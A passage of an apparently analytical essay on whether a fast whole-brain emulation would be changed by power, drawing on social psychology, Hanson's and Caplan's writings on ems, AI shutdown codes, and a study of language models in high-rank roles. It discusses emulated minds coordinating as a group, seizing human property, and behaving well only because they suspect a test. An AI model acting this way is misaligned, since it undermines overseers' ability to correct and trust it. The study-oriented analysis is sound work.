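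How much the threat of erasure frightened the copy would depend on what the volunteer believed. He might regard erasure as losing a day's memories if he thought of the backup as himself, but he would expect to die if he thought of it as somebody else. Pausing the copy would be milder than either, and no emperor could do anything like it, since even a prisoner goes on thinking.

Copies could also become allies. Mamluks who had trained together were loyal to one another as well as to their master, and copies of the same volunteer would remember the same childhood. If the company ran 50 of them and let them talk, they might start to act as an organized group.

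The length of service has no human parallel. A mamluk might serve for 20 years, which the copy would experience in about a week. A slave could hope to outlive a bad master, but an operator who stayed in the job for ten years would be in charge for 10,000 of the copy's years. Masters also kept slaves loyal by promising them freedom, but a promise to free the copy in five years would mean very little to it, because it would experience the wait as 5,000 years.

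The ability gap is also much smaller in these cases. Narcissus may have been a better administrator than Claudius, but he didn't think hundreds of times faster. These men show how able people behave under command, but they are much weaker evidence of how an enormous advantage in ability would affect such people.

### Present AI systems and shutdown

Today's AI systems are also highly capable, and developers require them to accept being stopped. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft released in September for public comment, would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The code also asserts that the models are not conscious. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves open whether its model, Claude, has moral status. Its chapter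 *Being Broadly Safe* asks Claude not to actively undermine authorised people who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop, but adds that this "does not mean blind obedience". Neither document is evidence that a model would feel humiliated by such rules. An emperor had to control people who already had wishes of their own, and the copy would begin with the volunteer's wishes. Developers, by contrast, use documents like these to train a model's dispositions, so the model may have nothing like a human's feelings about rank.

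## What the human evidence predicts for fast emulated minds

No human has ever thought 1,000 times faster than the people around them, so we can apply the human evidence to fast emulated minds only by analogy. A few writers have drawn that analogy, and they disagree about how far it holds.

### Gwern's notes on powerful people

Gwern wrote *Notes on the Psychology of Power* (2012), a summary of research on people in power, at the request of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of advanced AI. When a reader asked why, Gwern replied that the subject seemed relevant to what powerful uploads might do, and to future people generally if gaps in wealth and power keep growing.

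According to the summary, powerful people plan quickly, think abstractly and act on a single goal. They favour strict rules for their subordinates, make excuses for themselves and feel little stress when they lie. Gwern also credits them with seeing the wider picture and getting groups to cooperate.

Gwern warned that most of this evidence came from small laboratory experiments with minor shifts in power, and told readers to check any paper connected with Diederik Stapel. The summary has held up less well than these warnings, because larger studies have since given little support to the 2006 paper on perspective-taking or the several studies of rich people's bad behaviour cited in the notes.

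Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky reported in 2010 that powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but cheated more themselves. People who had gained power illegitimately showed the reverse pattern and judged themselves more strictly than others. Lammers says the committee that investigated Stapel's fraud cleared the paper. If the result is sound, a copy that became indispensable by accident might be hard on itself, while one that believed its speed entitled it to be in charge might not.

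Rustichini and Villeval asked people what would be fair in three economic games, had them play for money a week later, and then asked again. People changed their views of what was fair to suit their role and what they had done. Those in the stronger position shifted the norm in their own favour, and those in the weaker position agreed with them. So asking the copy whether it treats its operators fairly would be a poor check, and if the copy were in the stronger position, asking the operators might not be much better.

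### Hanson on speed and rank

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that uploads, or emulated minds, would differ from one another far more than people do in speed, experience and the bodies they could afford. He thought strong hierarchies might develop, with some uploads like "gods" compared with others.

His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulated minds, which he calls ems. Most of them work at about 1,000 times human speed, so the copy would be unremarkable there. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Managers and programmers run fast. Ems' speeds fall into clusters, each about eight times faster than the one below, and Hanson expects the clusters to become social classes with the fastest on top.

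In that world, speed and rank would go together partly because fast ems have important jobs and expensive hardware. Speed alone might not confer much status. Hanson's blog post *What Status Ems?* lists 21 things that might count for status among ems, including wealth, the number of other ems one commands and the total time one has experienced, but not speed. This fits the rank view better than the capability view. A copy that the company runs fast just to finish some code would have the speed without most of what usually comes with it.

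Hanson mostly predicts how others would regard fast ems, and says less about how being fast would change them. When he does describe their conduct, he has competition in mind, and expects ems to behave like people who get and keep power today, who promote themselves, ask directly for what they want and flatter their bosses. We would expect such flattery if ambitious people were copied most, but the approach-inhibition theory doesn't predict it for someone who feels powerful.

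### Caplan's objection and Hanson's reply

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, criticized this reasoning in a review for Econlib. Hanson often argues that because ems are copies of people, they will do what people do in the same situation. But he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, he thought, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

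Caplan added in another post for Econlib (2016) that owners would breed ems for docility, much as farmers breed animals, and so would have little reason to fear a rebellion. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he writes that owners would do this because docile slaves are more profitable, since their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how much they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He thought we could understand ems somewhat more submissive than today's workers in the same way. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for research showing otherwise. Caplan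 pointed him to work on the economics of slavery. Hanson read up on it and reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still couldn't find a reason to expect ems without human-like personalities.

Caplan is right that the choice of volunteer matters a lot, as Sabey's comparison of power with caffeine also implies. Hanson's reply doesn't fully answer Caplan's objection, because a company worried about trouble might prefer an obedient worker to the most productive one.

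But docility is how people behave toward those above them, and a clerk who never argues with his manager may still bully the office junior. A company that chose its volunteer by testing how well he took orders would learn something about how his copy would behave under command, but very little about how it would treat subordinates.

### One mind in four arrangements

Suppose the company makes four copies of the same volunteer, runs each at 1,000 times human speed, and gives each a different position.

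- The researcher works on problems the company sets. It sees nothing of the outside world except the questions, and the company can pause it.
- The adviser makes recommendations to the operators, who are free to refuse but hardly ever do. The company can pause it too.
- The manager supervises 100 emulations of other people running at ordinary human speed. It can reward them with extra running time or punish them by taking time away. The company can pause the manager.
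- The owner has its own computer and pays for electricity from savings. Nobody else may pause it, and it has no employees.

The three views make these predictions about power effects:

| | Control over others changes people | Feeling capable and independent is enough | People respond to signs of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | None | Some, while it isn't thinking about being paused | None, because nobody defers to it |
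| Adviser | None until the operators can't do without it | Clear effects, because it feels influential | Gracious if admired, overbearing if feared |
| Manager | Strong effects at any speed | Strong effects, and stronger than in a slow manager | Depends on whether the staff fear or admire it |
| Owner | None | Strong effects | None, unless others defer to it or it can harm them safely |

### The researcher

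The researcher gets its questions at nine in the morning and sends its answers at five, and the company pauses it overnight. Each shift lasts eleven months for the researcher, so it hears from another person about once a subjective year.

On the control view, this should not change the volunteer's character. Nobody depends on the researcher much, because the company could start a backup and ask it the same questions. The rank view also predicts no change, because answering a list of questions involves no deference or fear. Only the capability view allows for power effects. Eleven months of solving problems without receiving an order might make the researcher feel able and free, though at five o'clock it would be reminded that it wasn't free.

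The emulated researcher may have worse problems than arrogance. Hanson thought in 1994 that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. If the emulated researcher became short-tempered, loneliness would be a more likely cause than a feeling of power.

Good behaviour would also be hard to interpret. Hanson expects ems in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, and thinks this would make them especially loyal. A mind sealed in a box with a list of questions would have good reason to suspect a test, and might behave well because of it.

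### The adviser

Suppose the adviser makes 20 recommendations in a shift and the operators follow 19. In subjective time, it makes a recommendation every 17 days and is refused once in eleven months.

Under the control view, the operators' reasons for agreeing determine whether the adviser has power over them. If they check each recommendation and find it sensible, they don't depend on the adviser and it has no power over them. They do depend on it if they can no longer check and refusing might bring down the bank's systems. The adviser may be unable to tell which is the case, because it sees the same 19 acceptances either way.

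On the capability view, the reason hardly matters. The adviser could honestly agree with most of the statements on the Personal Sense of Power scale, including that it can get people to do what it wants. It should therefore become bolder, and perhaps less interested in others' advice, even though the operators can still refuse.

On the rank view, how the operators treat the adviser matters more than why they accept its recommendations. If they thank it and come back with more questions, it has prestige and will probably protect its reputation. If they seem afraid of it when they accept its recommendations, the same record of acceptances will probably make it overbearing.

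The human evidence suggests a fairly mild change at first, since students who persuaded someone with reasons came to see themselves as intelligent and friendly. The long run is less certain. An adviser that was rarely refused might stop believing that the operators could refuse, and Kipnis's metamorphic effects would then begin. The operators could occasionally turn down a harmless recommendation and explain why, which would hardly affect the company.

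### The manager

All three views predict that power will change the manager, but they differ on whether its speed adds to the change. On the control view, a manager at ordinary speed with the same power over running time should change just as much. On the capability view, the fast manager should change more, because it would feel superior as well as in charge. On the rank view, speed matters only if it makes the staff fear or admire the manager more.

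Speed would remove one of Fiske's reasons for inattention. A human boss with 100 subordinates can't think about each of them for long. In one outside hour, the fast manager could think about each of them for ten hours. It would have time to form an accurate picture of everybody, if it wanted to.

A ten-minute conversation to persuade a worker would take nearly a week of the manager's subjective time, while an order that the worker acknowledges after five seconds would take less than an hour and a half. The manager would have a practical reason to give orders rather than persuade, and in Kipnis's account the habit of giving orders leads people to look down on those who obey. So speed could make a manager worse even if the control view is right. A fair comparison with a slow manager would require the fast one to slow down for conversations, or to pause while the other person talks.

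Subordinates would also find it harder to restrain the manager. *A reciprocal influence model of social power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) draws on the idea that people in power must reckon with subordinates who can form alliances. If the manager's staff spent an hour agreeing on a joint complaint, the manager would have six subjective weeks to notice and break up the alliance.

Some of what looked like corruption might arise only because the copy lives through more time per outside day. Suppose the volunteer loses his temper badly about once every ten years. If his copy did so just as often by its own clock, the staff would see an outburst about every four days. Caplan used similar arithmetic in Econlib to challenge Hanson's hope that ems would leave humans their property. Caplan calculated that, if Hanson's general picture were right, even a 0.5% chance of seizure in each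 generation of ems would add up to about 40% in one human year, because so many generations would pass. But he expected ems to be too docile to pose a serious threat. The manager's speed would make outbursts more frequent for the staff only if they build up with time, for example through brooding. If frustrating conversations cause them, the manager would have no more per outside day than a slow manager who held the same conversations.

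One experiment in Gwern's notes gives a more hopeful picture of able managers. Eckel and colleagues had groups decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and gave the central position in each group to either the highest or the lowest scorer on a trivia quiz. In one version, players could pay to punish one another. High scorers in the central position punished less than low scorers did, and the others followed their example more. A manager whose staff respected its ability might likewise have less need to punish anyone. But high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways, and doing well on a quiz doesn't give anyone a lead like the copy's.

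### The owner

The difference between having freedom and having control over others is clearest when an emulated person owns the hardware they run on. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest that regulations could grant this ownership, in the way that people own their bodies. The emulated person would then be safe from their former operators but would have no power over them.

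The control view therefore predicts no power effects, while the capability view predicts strong ones, since the owner is very able and hard to interfere with. The company could compare the owner with the manager, whom it can still pause. If the manager became domineering and the owner didn't, that would be good evidence for the control view.

In the Polish surveys by Cislak and colleagues, people with more control over their own lives reported less aggression once the researchers accounted for power over others. Kim and May found that people who felt free were slightly more willing to consult others. So even if owning its hardware did change the copy, it might become calmer and more open, contrary to the usual fears about powerful minds.

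The rank view gives a less definite prediction. If the owner lives quietly and nobody pays it much attention, it has no sign of high rank to respond to. But its former operators have lost their main way of punishing it. If natural selection made people exploit an advantage only when they can do so safely, the owner's restraint would depend on other penalties, such as fines or losing its connection to the network.

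The owner might soon gain control. Linssen and Koene point out that people who can afford a faster emulation could do better in business or trading. An owner that grew rich and hired staff would become a manager whom nobody could pause, and all three views would then predict strong effects.

### Leaving out hormones or changing rewards

These predictions assume that the copy responds to its circumstances as the volunteer would. Linssen and Koene use "fidelity" to mean how closely an emulation's behaviour matches the original person's, and argue that every emulation will involve compromises. More biological detail generally makes the model more like the brain, but is harder to collect and takes more computing power to run. Researchers know of dozens of neurotransmitters and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how brain cells respond), but nobody knows which an emulation could do without.

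The chemicals behind emotion may matter most for the effects of power, since the emotional side of power is stronger than the cognitive side, as Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business. Testosterone also mattered in the experiments by Bendahan and colleagues. A copy whose model left out such hormones might run a department for a subjective century without the pleasure that makes some people want more power. It would still have the volunteer's memories and habits, so it might give orders the way his old boss did.

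Leaving things out could also make a mind worse. Hanson warned in 1994 that emulations that weren't quite good enough, such as those that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would probably go mad. If the model held stress hormones at their level on the day of the scan, and the volunteer was nervous about the scan, his copy might be on edge forever. If the company sped up the brain cells but ran the simulated bloodstream at its ordinary pace, a fright that would normally wear off in ten minutes would last the copy nearly a week.

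A company might also change the copy's rewards on purpose, perhaps to make it enjoy the work. A reader of *What Status Ems?* suggested that ems who could edit themselves might remove the desire for status because it made them unhappy. That would undermine the rank view's predictions, since a mind that didn't care about rank would have little reason to respond to signs of it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that only a limited set of such tweaks would work, because the brain is complex and poorly understood. When a reader of Caplan's review proposed keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part you could remove and still have the rest work.

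Running an emulation faster may make it less accurate. An emulation advances in small steps of simulated time, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. A computer that runs the copy at 1,000 times human speed could therefore run it at only about 500 times human speed with steps half as long. But steps that are too long can make simulated brain cells fire together when real ones wouldn't. If the company used longer steps to gain speed, a fast copy might behave oddly because it was a less accurate copy. To isolate the effect of speed, the company would have to run fast and slow copies with the same step length and level of detail.

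Linssen and Koene propose checking a copy's fidelity with tests of memory, planning, language, social understanding and many other abilities. The copy should match the person rather than improve on him, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. By the same logic, a copy of someone who becomes pompous when promoted should become pompous too. The company could check this only by putting the volunteer in charge of people before the scan and then putting his copy in charge, running at ordinary speed.

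They also expect that becoming an upload would itself change a person's personality, needs and goals, and suggest this could be a reason to run the first tests straight after the upload. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's delay would give the copy six weeks to change.

### Peers who think just as fast

In Hanson's economy, the copy would have billions of equals instead of none. It would spend most of its time with minds that answer at what seems to it a normal pace, argue with it and sometimes beat it. On the capability view, this should shrink the effects of speed, because people don't feel exceptional when everyone they know is just as quick. The slower humans outside might have little effect on how the copy sees itself.

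Meeting faster minds could even leave the copy feeling slow, like an operator. With speed clusters about eight times apart, the class above the copy would run at around 8,000 times human speed. If the copy took a minute by its own clock to answer a member of that class, the faster mind would experience an eight-minute wait.

Having equally fast peers wouldn't remove a fast mind's control over others, however. Human managers spend every day among people who think as fast as they do, and whatever effects power has on them occur anyway. If the control view is right, a fast manager of fast workers should show the usual effects. Peers would therefore do much more to reduce feelings of superiority than to reduce the effects of being in charge.

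### A gap larger than any between people

Even a perfect emulation would be in a situation that no human evidence covers. Experiments compare people with slightly more and slightly less power, or winners and losers of a short contest. To predict the effect of a 1,000-fold speed advantage, one has to assume how the effect grows with the gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that thinking twice as fast as one's colleagues raised a person's feeling of superiority by half a point on a seven-point scale. A 1,000-fold speedup is about ten doublings. If each doubling added the same amount, the copy would gain five points, nearly the whole scale. If the effect levelled off after two doublings, it would gain one point. If the effect grew in proportion to the extra speed, it would gain about 500 points, far beyond the scale's range. No existing data favour one of these assumptions over the others.

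The effect might also disappear when the gap is very large. People don't feel superior to trees for being faster, and the copy might likewise stop comparing itself with its operators if they came to seem more like part of its surroundings than like rivals. That might protect it from arrogance, but it wouldn't necessarily help the operators, because the copy might consult them even less than if it saw them as subordinates.

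The effects of aging could also be mistaken for effects of power. Hanson expects older ems to lie less and to be calmer, more trusting and more agreeable, as older people tend to be. The copy would age 50 years in 18 days, so it might mellow within a month for reasons unrelated to its position. He also expects minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, as their habits set. The copy would age 300 years in less than four months. If it then refused to listen to new ideas, the cause might be its age rather than its power.

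### Language models in powerful roles

Researchers can't yet experiment on emulated people, but they can assign language models roles with more or less power. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models, the newest of which was GPT-5, roles from 14 pairs such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. Human judges agreed that one character ranked higher than the other in 96.5% of the character pairs.

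The researchers then had the characters talk to each other. In 576 conversations about a shared task, they counted pronouns, because earlier research found that human leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other people do. In other conversations, one character tried to change the other's mind or asked for something harmful that a model ought to refuse. These are the results for GPT-5 and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model:

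| | GPT-5, low rank | GPT-5, high rank | Qwen, low rank | Qwen, high rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" and similar, % of words | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| "We", "us" and similar, % of words | 3.15 | 3.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Persuaded the other character, % | 15.7 | 18.2 | 25.0 | 30.9 |
| Got a harmful request granted, % | 5.2 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 11.5 |

Four of the six models showed the human pattern in pronouns, most clearly GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In all six, high-ranking characters more often persuaded others and got harmful requests granted. People of lower rank are also supposed to adapt their style more to the other speaker's, but the researchers found no significant difference in this between high- and low-ranking characters.

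Most of these results concern how others respond to a boss, not how being a boss changes someone. Only the results on pronouns and style adaptation describe the powerful character's own behaviour, and a principal may say "we" because she speaks for a school. The high-ranking characters also had titles but nothing to give or withhold, so the experiment tests rank more than control. GPT-5 judged whether the persuasion and the harmful requests had succeeded. It agreed with human judges about 80% of the time, but since it responds to rank as a participant, it might also favour high-ranking characters as a judge.

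Even a flawless version would provide little evidence about the copy. Language models learn from human text, which contains many examples of how bosses talk. A novelist who has never managed anyone can write a convincing tyrant, and a model can do the same without anything in it working like a human's response to power. Models would probably learn to play corrupt bosses even if people were wrong to believe that power corrupts.

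A negative result would be just as hard to interpret. Vijjini and colleagues suggest that training the GPT models to be concise and neutral made them adapt their style less. An emulated brain would have had no such training, and it would keep the volunteer's feelings about rank, including any he had never put into words.
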